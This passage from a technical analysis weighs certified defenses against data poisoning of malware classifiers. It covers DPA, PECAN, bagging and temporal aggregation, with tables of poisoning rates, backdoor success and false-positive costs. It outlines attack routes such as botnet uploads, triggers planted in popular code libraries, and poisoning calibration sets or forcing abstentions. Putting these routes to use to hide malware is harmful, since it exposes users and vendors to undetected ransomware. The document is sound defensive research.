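|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate: PECAN, 200 parts | 600,000 | 50 modified | 0.008% | Highest possible radius |
| Attack: mislabelled variants of one app | 32,900 | 5 | 0.015% | Three models flag the app |
| Certificate: DPA, 3,000 parts | 600,000 | 600 modified | 0.1% | Covers 79% of test files |
| Attack: three-feature backdoor, neural network | 600,000 | 600 | 0.1% | 67% of malware missed |
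| Certificate: bagging, bags of 280 | 600,000 | 900 modified | 0.15% | Covers 68.5% of test files |
| Certificate: DPA, 3,000 parts | 600,000 | 1,500 added | 0.25% | Highest possible radius |
| Attack: eight-feature backdoor, boosted trees | 600,000 | 1,500 | 0.25% | Over half of malware missed |
| Attack: mislabelled altered malware, boosted trees | At most 220,000 | At most 1,100 | 0.5% | Misses rise from 26% to 93% |
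| Attack: backdoor in malware-like files, boosted trees | 120,000 | 1,200 | 1% | Up to 99% of malware missed |
| Attack: eight-feature backdoor, boosted trees | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% | Over 97% of malware missed |
| Attack: backdoor for one file, boosted trees | 600,000 | 52,200 | 8.7% | File never detected |

The counts for the mislabelled malware are upper limits. Košťál and Jureček tested rates of up to 20% with a pool of roughly 44,000 altered files, so their training set cannot have been much larger than 220,000 unless they used some files twice.

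DPA handles the TikTok attack easily. Suppose the vendor split the 32,900 apps into 164 parts of about 200. A benign verdict would withstand five added files if just 87 of the 164 base models (53%) voted for it. The attack also uses no trigger, so DPA's guarantee applies in full.

The guarantees are too small for backdoor attacks that poison 1% of the training data. These attacks use four times as much poison as DPA or PECAN could cover with 3,000 base models, even if the models voted unanimously.

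All of these attacks targeted a single model without a certified defense. An attacker might need more poison to overturn a vote of 3,000 models, so an attack larger than the certified radius would not necessarily succeed against the ensemble.

### How many files can an attacker place?

Percentages from laboratory datasets amount to many files at commercial scale. In a training set of 100 million files, a size within the range vendors need, 0.1% is 100,000 files and 1% is a million.

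Shapira and colleagues estimate that their attack would need a few million uploads to succeed every time. They concede that this limits an attacker who uploads the files directly, but argue that a large botnet could upload them from disguised addresses. VirusTotal receives millions of files a day, which would help to hide the poison. They also describe a route with no obvious limit, in which the attacker hides the trigger in a contribution to a popular code library. Ordinary developers would then build it into their own programs, which other people would upload. The attacker could not choose which programs carried the trigger, but the attack also worked with random benign files when more of them were used.

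Poisoned files take little effort to make. Košťál and Jureček produced nearly 78,000 altered malware files with five automatic tools. For their Android study, Lan and colleagues used a script to unpack and rebuild 20,769 harmless apps, and it worked on 97.7% of them. A clean-label attacker needs little more than the ability to alter files this way.

Getting false labels is harder. Košťál and Jureček's files fooled the EMBER classifier over 90% of the time, but most leading antivirus products still resisted them. If antivirus products catch most of an attacker's files, the attack can backfire, because the vendor trains on correctly labelled examples of the attacker's techniques. On the first dataset, poisoning helped the attacker only when at least a fifth of the added files had false labels. When a tenth or fewer did, the detector generally became better at catching altered malware.

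Training on a random sample of the feed doesn't lower the poisoning rate. If the vendor keeps one file in ten, only about a tenth of the attacker's uploads get in, but with parts of a fixed size the certified radius also falls to a tenth, so it is no larger relative to the number of poisoned files.

Removing near-duplicates would help more against attacks that rely on many variants of one file, such as the one on TikTok, than against a backdoor, whose poisoned files can be quite different programs that share only a few feature values. It also conflicts with DPA. Removing near-duplicates from the pooled data voids the certificate, while removing them separately within each part misses most variants, because their hashes scatter them across parts. If an attacker adds 100 variants to the training data of a detector with 3,000 parts, most will be the only variant in their part.

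Evidence of real contamination consists of one well-known case, the altered ransomware on VirusTotal that AVID records. PromptRiskDB dates it to 2020. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* says McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples within a short time. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the original case text, adds that several vendors began to classify the files as that family even though most of the files would not run.

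This shows that someone can get many junk files into a shared feed and that vendors will accept the label. It doesn't give a poisoning rate for any vendor's training set, and whoever did it may not have been trying to poison a detector. No public study seems to have measured how much of a commercial training set attackers control, so a vendor choosing a radius has to guess.

### When one mistake mislabels thousands of files

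A certified radius counts poisoned samples one by one, but labelling errors often have a common cause. Vendors combine the verdicts of many antivirus engines on the assumption that the others will not repeat one engine's mistake. The engines often disagree (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*), but they can also make the same mistake.

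Lan and colleagues planted a small, known malicious artefact in harmless apps, where it had no effect on how the apps ran. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal and, on average, 13 of 62 engines flagged each one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps they rebuilt without the artefact and uploaded. The engines recognised the same artefact, so their agreement was not independent evidence. A rule that requires five detections could label such apps as malware. The first EMBER release required more than 40 detections, so it would have left them out as doubtful.

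The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose several engines adopt a faulty signature that matches a component in 5,000 legitimate programs, and all 5,000 enter EMBER's training set labeled "malware". This one mistake affects 0.8% of the training data, over three times the largest share DPA can cover with 3,000 parts. If the files fall into parts at random, they reach about 2,430 of the 3,000 base models, which is too many for DPA to certify even a unanimous vote.

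A vendor could try to limit the effect of related files by putting them in the same part, since DPA's proof allows any rule that assigns a file using only the file itself. For example, hashing each program's list of imported functions would group programs with the same list, so an error that affected only those programs could change only one vote. But if a malware family always used the same list, only one base model would train on that family, and the other 2,999 might vote benign. An attacker could also vary the imports to spread poison across the parts. This approach suits accidental errors better than attacks, and even then it could reduce accuracy too much.

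### Does an attack need a fixed number of files or a fixed share?

If DPA's parts stay the same size, its radius grows in proportion to the number of training files. This helps a great deal against an attack that always needs about 1,000 files, but not against one that always needs 1% of the dataset.

| Training files | 1% of the files | Highest radius with parts of 200 | Base models needed | Highest radius with 3,000 parts |
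|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 3.2 million | 32,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1,500 |

With 100 million files, DPA could in principle withstand 250,000 additions, far more than most criminals are likely to upload. But the vendor would have to run half a million base models on every file, each trained on only 200 examples. Keeping the number of parts at 3,000 would make the base models much more accurate but would not change the radius. The limit in the lethal dose conjecture, by contrast, rises in proportion to the amount of training data.

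Severi and colleagues' account of how backdoors work suggests that some attacks need only a fixed number of poisoned samples, while others need more as the dataset grows. To shift the decision boundary, poisoned samples have to outweigh the ordinary samples near them. If the trigger combines values that never occur together in real programs, there are no ordinary samples nearby, so the same number of poisoned samples may be enough however large the dataset becomes. If the trigger imitates a common pattern, many real programs already carry it, and their number grows with the dataset, so the attacker has to add more poison.

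No published malware experiment appears to have kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while enlarging the dataset, which would be the obvious way to test whether an attack's success depends on that number or on the poisoned share. Two studies allow a rough comparison, because both used the same strategy for choosing trigger values and put the trigger into random benign files. Utomo and colleagues hid about 70% of the malware with 1,200 poisoned samples in 120,000 (1%). Severi and colleagues hid over half with 1,500 in 600,000 (0.25%) and over 97% with 6,000 in 600,000 (1%). At the same 1% rate, the attack with more poisoned samples hid more malware, which suggests that the share is not all that matters. This evidence is weak, however, because the triggers differed in size and the studies used different EMBER releases.

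Lan and colleagues tested an attack meant to degrade a detector's overall performance, keeping the poisoned share of the training data constant across dataset sizes. With 1% poison, a neural network's detection rate fell by about 20 points when it had 800 training apps and by about 12 points when it had around 32,000. Boosted trees lost about five points with the smaller dataset and about one with the larger. The results varied so much between runs that the difference between the two dataset sizes may be due to chance. They do show that eight poisoned apps can harm a model with 800 training apps.

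Whether backdoors depend on the share or the number of poisoned samples also affects how DPA behaves beyond its certified radius. If an attacker poisons 1% of EMBER at random, each part of 200 files receives two poisoned samples on average, so a typical base model faces the same poisoning rate as a single model trained on all the data. If backdoors depend on the share, most base models will learn the trigger and the vote will fail. If they depend on the number, two samples may be too few for a base model to learn the trigger, and the ensemble could withstand an attack four times larger than its highest possible certified radius. Counting how many base models learn a backdoor at 1% would help settle this.

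### Counting months instead of files

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that the number of poisoned samples is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Anyone who can post one file online can usually post many more, or pose as many users. Time is harder to fake, because an attacker who starts today can't upload a file last year. They therefore measure an attack by the dates on which its samples became available:

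earliness = end of data collection − date of first poisoned sample + 1

duration = date of last poisoned sample − date of first poisoned sample + 1

A guarantee in these terms holds for any number of poisoned samples, provided that the attack started recently enough or ended quickly enough.

Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains one base model in each period, such as a month, on the data from the last n periods. The k most recent models then vote. If an attack began τ periods ago, only the last τ models can have learned from it. Let a and b be the votes for and against the verdict among the older k − τ models. For τ up to k, the verdict is safe if

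a ≥ b + τ + t,

where t again allows for ties. The proof is the same as DPA's, except that the attacker controls the latest τ models instead of any r.

Suppose a detector has 24 models, each trained on one month of data. If all 24 flag a piece of ransomware, the verdict is safe against any attack that began up to 11 months ago, because the 13 older models outvote the 11 newer ones. The verdict is also safe against attacks that lasted up to 11 months, whenever they took place. If each model instead used three months of data, a poisoned file could reach three models, and the limit on duration would fall to nine months.

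This method suits some of the problems above. If someone uploads thousands of ransomware variants within one month, as may have happened in the VirusTotal case, they can change only one of the 24 votes. A faulty antivirus signature that causes wrong labels for two weeks can affect one or two. The vendor trains only one new model a month and keeps the old ones, so the method adds little work to regular retraining. Each model also has far more training data than in DPA. EMBER2024 has 3.2 million files from 16 months, or about 200,000 a month, a thousand times as many as in the 200-file parts.

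The method depends on reliable dates. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker cannot set them directly, which is reasonable if the vendor uses the date a platform first received the file. The compile time inside a program is unreliable because an attacker can write any value there. Some malware collections lack suitable dates. Košťál and Jureček could not split their data by time because they did not know when the samples were first discovered. A faulty signature introduced today could also affect every month at once if the vendor rescans old files and retrains the old models on the new labels.

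A more serious difficulty is that malware changes quickly. Suppose a new ransomware family appeared three months ago. The three latest models may detect it, but if the other 21 were trained on nothing like it and vote benign, the detector will miss it. This wrong verdict will also come with a guarantee that no attack begun in the last 12 months could have changed it. Training each model on more months of data would not help the older models, since the family did not exist when the vendor trained them.

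Wang and Feizi tested the method only on sorting news headlines into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could certify a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy without poisoning fell only slightly. Malware could be considerably harder because, although news topics also change, headline writers aren't trying to avoid recognition.

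A patient attacker can also defeat the guarantee by uploading some poison every month for a year. A trigger in a popular code library would spread poison this way automatically as developers released new versions of their programs. Temporal aggregation is therefore most useful against sudden floods of files, while DPA limits small attacks whenever they occur. With one month of data per model, temporal aggregation also certifies predictions against a number of poisoned samples, but at most 12, because there are only 24 votes.

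### Two readings of a small radius

On a favourable reading, a certificate is useful even if it doesn't cover every attack. It rules out the small ones, which take the least effort and are the hardest to notice, and larger ones should be easier for a filter to catch, as Zhang and colleagues argued for PECAN. Some of Utomo and colleagues' results support this. When the trigger used rare values, the Isolation Forest filter found every poisoned sample.

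The unfavourable reading is that the attacks that matter already exceed the radius, and that larger attacks are not necessarily easier to detect. Utomo and colleagues also tested triggers built from less conspicuous values. At the same 1% rate on EMBER, one of these hid 94% of the malware, and Isolation Forest found only 6% of the poison. Another, based on a strategy from Severi and colleagues, hid 87% of the malware, and the filter found none of the poison. Detection depended much more on the trigger than on the amount of poison.

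The two defenses are also hard to combine in practice. A filter that deletes files from the pooled data voids DPA's certificate, while a filter that runs separately within each part would have to find about two poisoned files among 200. The vendor could instead use the filter only as an alarm and leave the training data unchanged until someone has investigated. The certificates would then remain valid for whatever the filter missed.

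The case that the guarantees are large enough is stronger for trigger-less attacks that protect or discredit one particular file, since these can succeed with a handful of samples and DPA can certify against hundreds. For backdoors, the evidence suggests that the guarantees are too small. Vendors could judge this better from their own records by counting the files in the largest burst of related uploads they have ever received, or the labels that changed when an antivirus company withdrew a faulty signature. If either number is well above the certified radius, the guarantee doesn't cover events as large as some the vendor has already seen.

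## What do these defenses cost at the false-positive rates detectors need?

The certified results on EMBER are accuracy figures from a test set that is half malware. Vendors instead set a limit on false alarms and measure how much malware the detector finds within that limit. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of about 80 benign files to 1 malicious file on a typical network. It gives about 0.1% as the highest acceptable false-positive rate for production detectors, and 0.001% or less as the preferred rate.

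### Why accuracy misleads

The counts in the table are calculated, not measured, for a detector that scans a million benign files and 12,500 malicious ones, which matches the 80-to-1 ratio. The first two rows use Anderson and Roth's results for undefended boosted trees. The third uses the 82.7% clean accuracy of bagging with bags of 300 and assumes the same error rate on malware and benign files.

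| Detector | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Malware detected | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, strict threshold | 0.1% | 93.0% | 1,000 | 11,600 | 8% |
| Boosted trees, looser threshold | 1% | 98.2% | 10,000 | 12,300 | 45% |
| Bagging, errors evenly split | 17.3% | 82.7% | 173,000 | 10,300 | 94% |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 65% could also have 82.7% accuracy. A vendor might consider using that detector but not the one in the table, even though their accuracy is the same.

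The more accurate of two models can even detect less malware at a low false-positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a group of 16 boosted-tree models on the later EMBER release. The logistic regression was slightly more accurate, at 94.7% against 94.0%. With thresholds set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, however, the boosted trees detected 69.5% of the malware and the logistic regression detected none.

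Neither the BagFlip paper nor the PECAN paper gives a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Both report accuracy, and the PECAN paper also reports attack success and abstention. No other study of certified poisoning defenses for malware appears to give a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate either. The closest is *RS-Del* (2023), which sets malware detectors' false-positive rates to 0.5% before comparing them, but it certifies them against evasion rather than poisoning.

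### What undefended detectors achieve

Any certified defense has to compete with these detection rates:

| Detector | Dataset | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (Anderson and Roth) | First EMBER release | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes (Anderson and Roth) | First EMBER release | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| 16 boosted-tree models (Nguyen and colleagues) | Later EMBER release | 88.1% | 69.5% |
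| Boosted trees (Joyce and colleagues) | EMBER2024 | 94.5% | Plotted, but no figure given |

The detection rates in the third row are lower partly because the later release is harder and partly because the test was stricter, since the researchers chose the thresholds without looking at the test files. The actual false-positive rates were 1.8% and 0.155%, so even these detection rates came with more false alarms than intended.

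Voting might help certified defenses at low false-positive rates. Nguyen and colleagues averaged five neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, all trained on a dataset of 20 million files from the security company Sophos. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the average detected 80% of the malware, compared with an expected 69% for a single network. But each of those networks trained on the full training set, whereas a DPA base model on EMBER trains on 200 files. Nobody has measured whether the gain from voting makes up for training each model on so few files.

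### Raising the vote threshold

The simplest way to reduce DPA's false alarms is to require more than a majority before flagging a file. Let m be the number of base models that vote "malware", and let t now be the number of such votes needed to flag a file. As Wang and colleagues note, one poisoned sample can change at most one vote. A flagged file therefore stays flagged as long as m − r is at least t, and an unflagged file stays unflagged as long as m + r is below t. The certified radii against added samples are

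r = m − t for a flagged file, and

r = t − 1 − m for an unflagged one.

The table applies these formulas to a detector with 3,000 parts. All the figures are arithmetic.

| Votes needed to flag | Radius of a unanimous malware verdict | Radius of a unanimous benign verdict | A file with 2,800 malware votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501 (majority) | 1,499 (0.25% of EMBER) | 1,500 (0.25%) | Flagged, radius 1,299 |
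| 2,100 | 900 (0.15%) | 2,099 (0.35%) | Flagged, radius 700 |
| 2,700 | 300 (0.05%) | 2,699 (0.45%) | Flagged, radius 100 |
| 2,970 | 30 (0.005%) | 2,969 (0.49%) | Not flagged, radius 169 |

The certified radii for unanimous benign and unanimous malware votes always add up to 2,999, so any increase in the benign radius reduces the malware radius by the same amount. If the attacker modifies samples instead of adding them, each change can affect two votes, so the radii are about half as large.

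A higher threshold therefore makes it easier for a criminal to hide ransomware and harder for an attacker to get a harmless program flagged, an attack that Yang and colleagues call defamation. It can also turn a correct, certified verdict into a wrong one with a larger certified radius. For example, a majority rule flags malware that has 2,000 votes, with a radius of 499, but a detector with a threshold of 2,700 calls the same malware benign, with a radius of 699.

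The same trade-off can arise when a vendor labels the training data. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues labelled a file benign only if all 13 antivirus engines agreed. An attacker who wants malware labelled benign must then fool all 13, but one false positive is enough to mislabel a harmless program as malicious.

Researchers could report how poisoning affects the detection and false-positive rates without training new models, because they need only the vote counts for the test files. With r added samples, the detection rate can't fall below the share of malware with at least t + r votes, and the false-positive rate can't rise above the share of benign files with at least t − r votes.

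### What DPA's errors imply

No paper gives the vote counts needed to find DPA's false-positive rate on EMBER, but Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Of the 200,000 clean test files, 15.7%, or about 31,480, were misclassified by at least 2,700 of the 3,000 base models.

If the vendor flags any file with at least 2,701 malware votes, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 100 false alarms among the 100,000 benign test files. The other 31,380 errors would then have to be malware that almost every base model classified as benign. The share of certified correct verdicts would imply a detection rate between 58% and 69%, compared with 93% for undefended boosted trees on the same release.

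Even this case requires almost all of the errors to be on malware. If they were split evenly, the false-positive rate at 2,701 votes would be about 16%. The vendor would then need an even higher threshold, which would put the radius of every malware verdict below 299 added samples. Better base models, perhaps boosted trees, could change these results.

Bagging has a similar problem. If a file needs 90% of the ideal vote to be flagged, a unanimous verdict with bags of 300 withstands 210 added samples, down from 1,387 under a majority rule. With only 1,000 base models, the statistical safety margin reduces this to about 170. These figures follow from the bagging formula for added samples, with 0.9 in place of one half.

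### Making each base model stricter

A vendor can also reduce false alarms by having each base model vote "malware" only when its score for a file exceeds a high cutoff. The ensemble would still use a majority vote, so a unanimous malware verdict would keep its radius of 1,499. However, the base models would cast fewer malware votes on most files, so many malware verdicts would lose some of their margin.

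For example, suppose all 3,000 models give a piece of ransomware a score above 0.5, but only 2,200 give it a score above 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a threshold of 2,700 votes, its radius is 300. With a cutoff of 0.9 and a majority vote, its radius is 699. The second rule might miss a file with more moderate scores that the first rule would detect.

When the number of models is odd, the second rule flags a file exactly when its median score is above c. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) links guarantees for numerical predictions to guarantees for yes-or-no decisions. It proves that its partition-based certificate matches DPA's when there are two classes and an odd number of models. *RS-Del* also controls false positives by adjusting its base model's cutoff, though its certificate is for evasion. No study has compared the rules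 on poisoned malware data, so it is unknown which would detect more malware at the same false-positive rate and radius.

### Choosing a threshold without breaking the proof

Both rules require the vendor to choose a threshold, which takes a lot of data. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier malware studies for choosing thresholds on the test set, because a vendor can't see future files. They found that this practice could distort the reported detection rate by over 30% in relative terms. The threshold should come from a separate set of files, known as a calibration set.

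Their rule of thumb is that a test should be large enough to produce at least 100 false alarms. This takes 100,000 benign files at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 10 million at 0.001%. Even with a reasonable amount of data, a detector can miss its target rate. The boosted-tree detector that Dolejš and colleagues trained with a target of 0.5% had a false-positive rate of 3.2% on held-out files.

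A DPA part with 200 files has only about 100 benign ones, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms among them. If a base model flagged none of 100 additional benign test files, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The base models don't each have to reach 0.1%, because the vote can remove errors that only a few of them make. But the vendor still needs a large calibration set to choose how many votes to require.

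If the calibration set comes from a public feed, an attacker can poison it too. With 100,000 benign calibration files and a target of 0.1%, the vendor chooses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 100 of them. An attacker could add 100 harmless programs that look very much like malware to the base models. These would account for all 100 allowed false positives, so the vendor would have to raise the threshold until it flagged none of the original files. Some previously caught malware would then get through. The attack takes 100 files, although DPA's majority vote can withstand up to 1,500 poisoned training files.

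Mislabelled malware has the same effect. If the calibration set contained 100 malicious files that no antivirus product had yet detected, and the base models recognised them, those correct detections would count as false positives. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 such files while building EMBER2024, so a vendor can't assume that the number is negligible.

Trusted calibration files remove this risk but do not fully restore the radius. If the vendor recalculates the threshold after every round of training, poisoned training samples can also change the votes on the calibration files. In the worst case, r added samples take r votes away from a piece of malware and raise the threshold by r. The malware verdict is certain to hold only if

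m ≥ t + 2r.

With a threshold of 2,700, a unanimous verdict can then withstand 150 added samples instead of 300. If s calibration files may also be poisoned, the vendor must replace t with the threshold that allows s fewer false alarms.

Fixing the threshold in advance avoids the factor of two, but the false-positive rate may then drift as software changes. A vendor could also calibrate on its own vetted programs, if those programs resemble what customers run. Anderson and Roth found that the Adobe Malware Classifier, whose benign training files came largely from Windows itself, flagged 53% of the benign files in EMBER's test set. They could not tell whether the narrow selection or the age of the training data caused this.

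### Who handles the files without a verdict?

When a detector abstains, someone else has to judge the file. At DPA's abstention rate of 5.2% on clean EMBER files, 52,000 out of a million benign files would get no verdict, compared with the 1,000 false alarms that a 0.1% limit allows. Reviewing those 52,000 files at ten minutes each would take an analyst nearly 8,700 hours. At PECAN's abstention rate of 56.4%, 564,000 files would get no verdict.

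Few organisations could review so many files by hand, so most would need an automatic rule for files without a verdict. In the three-feature backdoor test, PECAN would have stopped 97.8% of the malware if the operator blocked all such files, and 29.5% if the operator allowed them. A published detection rate therefore means little unless readers know which rule it assumes.

A second detector could decide these cases, perhaps by running the file in a virtual machine. But the certificate doesn't cover the second detector's output, and if that detector was trained on the same feed, the same attacker may have poisoned it too.

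Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may also cause abstentions on purpose. This takes less poison than reversing a verdict. Suppose a detector with 3,000 parts uses a majority vote and abstains unless the radius is at least 600 added samples. A piece of ransomware with 2,400 malware votes has a radius of 899. An attacker would need at least 900 poisoned samples to get it classified as benign, but 300 might be enough to make the detector abstain. If the operator allows files without a verdict, the abstention lets the ransomware through.

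The criminal could get the same result through evasion, without poisoning any data, by altering the ransomware until the base models disagree. Someone could also submit thousands of ambiguous files to overwhelm the analysts.

A required radius can also conflict with a strict vote threshold. If a detector needs 2,700 votes to flag a file and a radius of 600 to issue a verdict, it can never flag a file, because even a unanimous malware verdict has a radius of only 300. It would classify some files as benign and abstain on the rest.

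Abstention is more useful when it picks out the files that most need attention. Nguyen and colleagues found that their boosted trees were less certain about files they misclassified and about malware from new families. They suggest sending uncertain files to an analyst or a slower detector. Disagreement among DPA's base models might also identify files to send, but files that a large majority of the models misclassify would never reach the analyst.

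### Training hundreds or thousands of models

Training is cheaper than the number of models suggests, because each one sees only a small part of the data. These are the published times:

| Method and data | Models | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER (Anderson and Roth) | 1 | 3 hours |
| MalConv, EMBER (Anderson and Roth) | 1 | 10 days on two graphics processors |
| PECAN, EMBER (Zhang and colleagues) | 200 | 1.3 hours |
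| PECAN, EMBER (Zhang and colleagues) | 400 | 0.6 hours |
| PECAN, MNIST (Zhang and colleagues) | 600 | 5.0 hours |
| PECAN, MNIST (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,000 | 10.5 hours |
| DPA, MNIST (Levine and Feizi) | 3,000 | 13.5 hours |
| Bagging or BagFlip, MNIST (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,000 | About 16 hours |

The 400 PECAN models took less time to train than the 200 because they made half as many passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues do not give a training time for the 3,000 models in their backdoor test on EMBER, which made 300 passes. If the time depended only on the number of passes, training would have taken about four hours. It probably took longer, since each pass on MNIST took about 60% longer with 3,000 models than with 600.

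Preparing the data can take longer than any of this. Anderson and Roth needed 20 hours on a laptop to turn EMBER's raw features into vectors. Splitting the data does not add to this time, because the software processes each file only once.

Some improvements to DPA would take much more computation. Finite aggregation with d = 32 would lengthen a four-hour run to more than five days and slightly increase the radius on close votes. At the speed of the original four-hour run, a commercial-scale set of 100 million files would take about 650 hours on one processor, or less than a day on 30 or more.

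### Querying them

The larger computing burden comes after training, because every base model has to examine every file. A million files a day would require three billion model runs, or about 35,000 a second. A data centre may be able to handle this if the models are small. Running them on a customer's computer is harder because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, antivirus models must be small and fast enough not to interrupt the user. Even with ensembles of 5 to 16 models, they warned that the extra computation might rule out use on some devices.

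Total size depends heavily on the type of model. Anderson and Roth's boosted trees have fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, so 3,000 copies would have at most 30 million, or about 120 megabytes at four bytes each. Trees trained on 200 files would probably be smaller. Three thousand copies of MalConv would have about three billion parameters.

Narrower neural networks would reduce the computation needed. For the image networks they studied, Wang and Feizi note that computation in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so halving the width cuts it to about a quarter. To run 3,000 networks with the computation of one, the vendor would have to make each about 55 times narrower. The vendor could also use fewer models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues got strong guarantees from a few models, but only against flipped labels.

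The vendor could also run an ordinary detector first and query the ensemble only about the files that detector flags. An alarm would then require both to flag the file, so the ensemble's certified benign verdicts would still hold. Its malware verdicts would lose their guarantee, because an attacker could poison the first detector so that the ransomware never reached the ensemble. This arrangement suits a vendor who is more worried about false alarms than about missed malware.

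### Retraining

A DPA vendor that retrains 3,000 EMBER-sized models every month would need about 48 hours of processor time a year, based on the four-hour estimate. Retraining only the models whose parts have changed would save little. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2014 figure of at least two million new malicious files a month, or an average of over 600 for each of the 3,000 parts.

Corrections between rounds take much less computation. If an antivirus company withdraws one faulty label, the vendor has to retrain only the base model trained on that file, which would take a few seconds. With a single detector, the vendor would have to retrain on the whole dataset.

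Bagging is less convenient because each base model is trained on a sample from the whole dataset, so the vendor normally draws new bags and retrains all 1,000 models.

The vendor also needs to check each new ensemble's false-positive rate on recent benign files that the attacker could not have supplied. At a target of 0.1%, each check requires about 100,000 trusted files, and collecting them may cost more than training the models.
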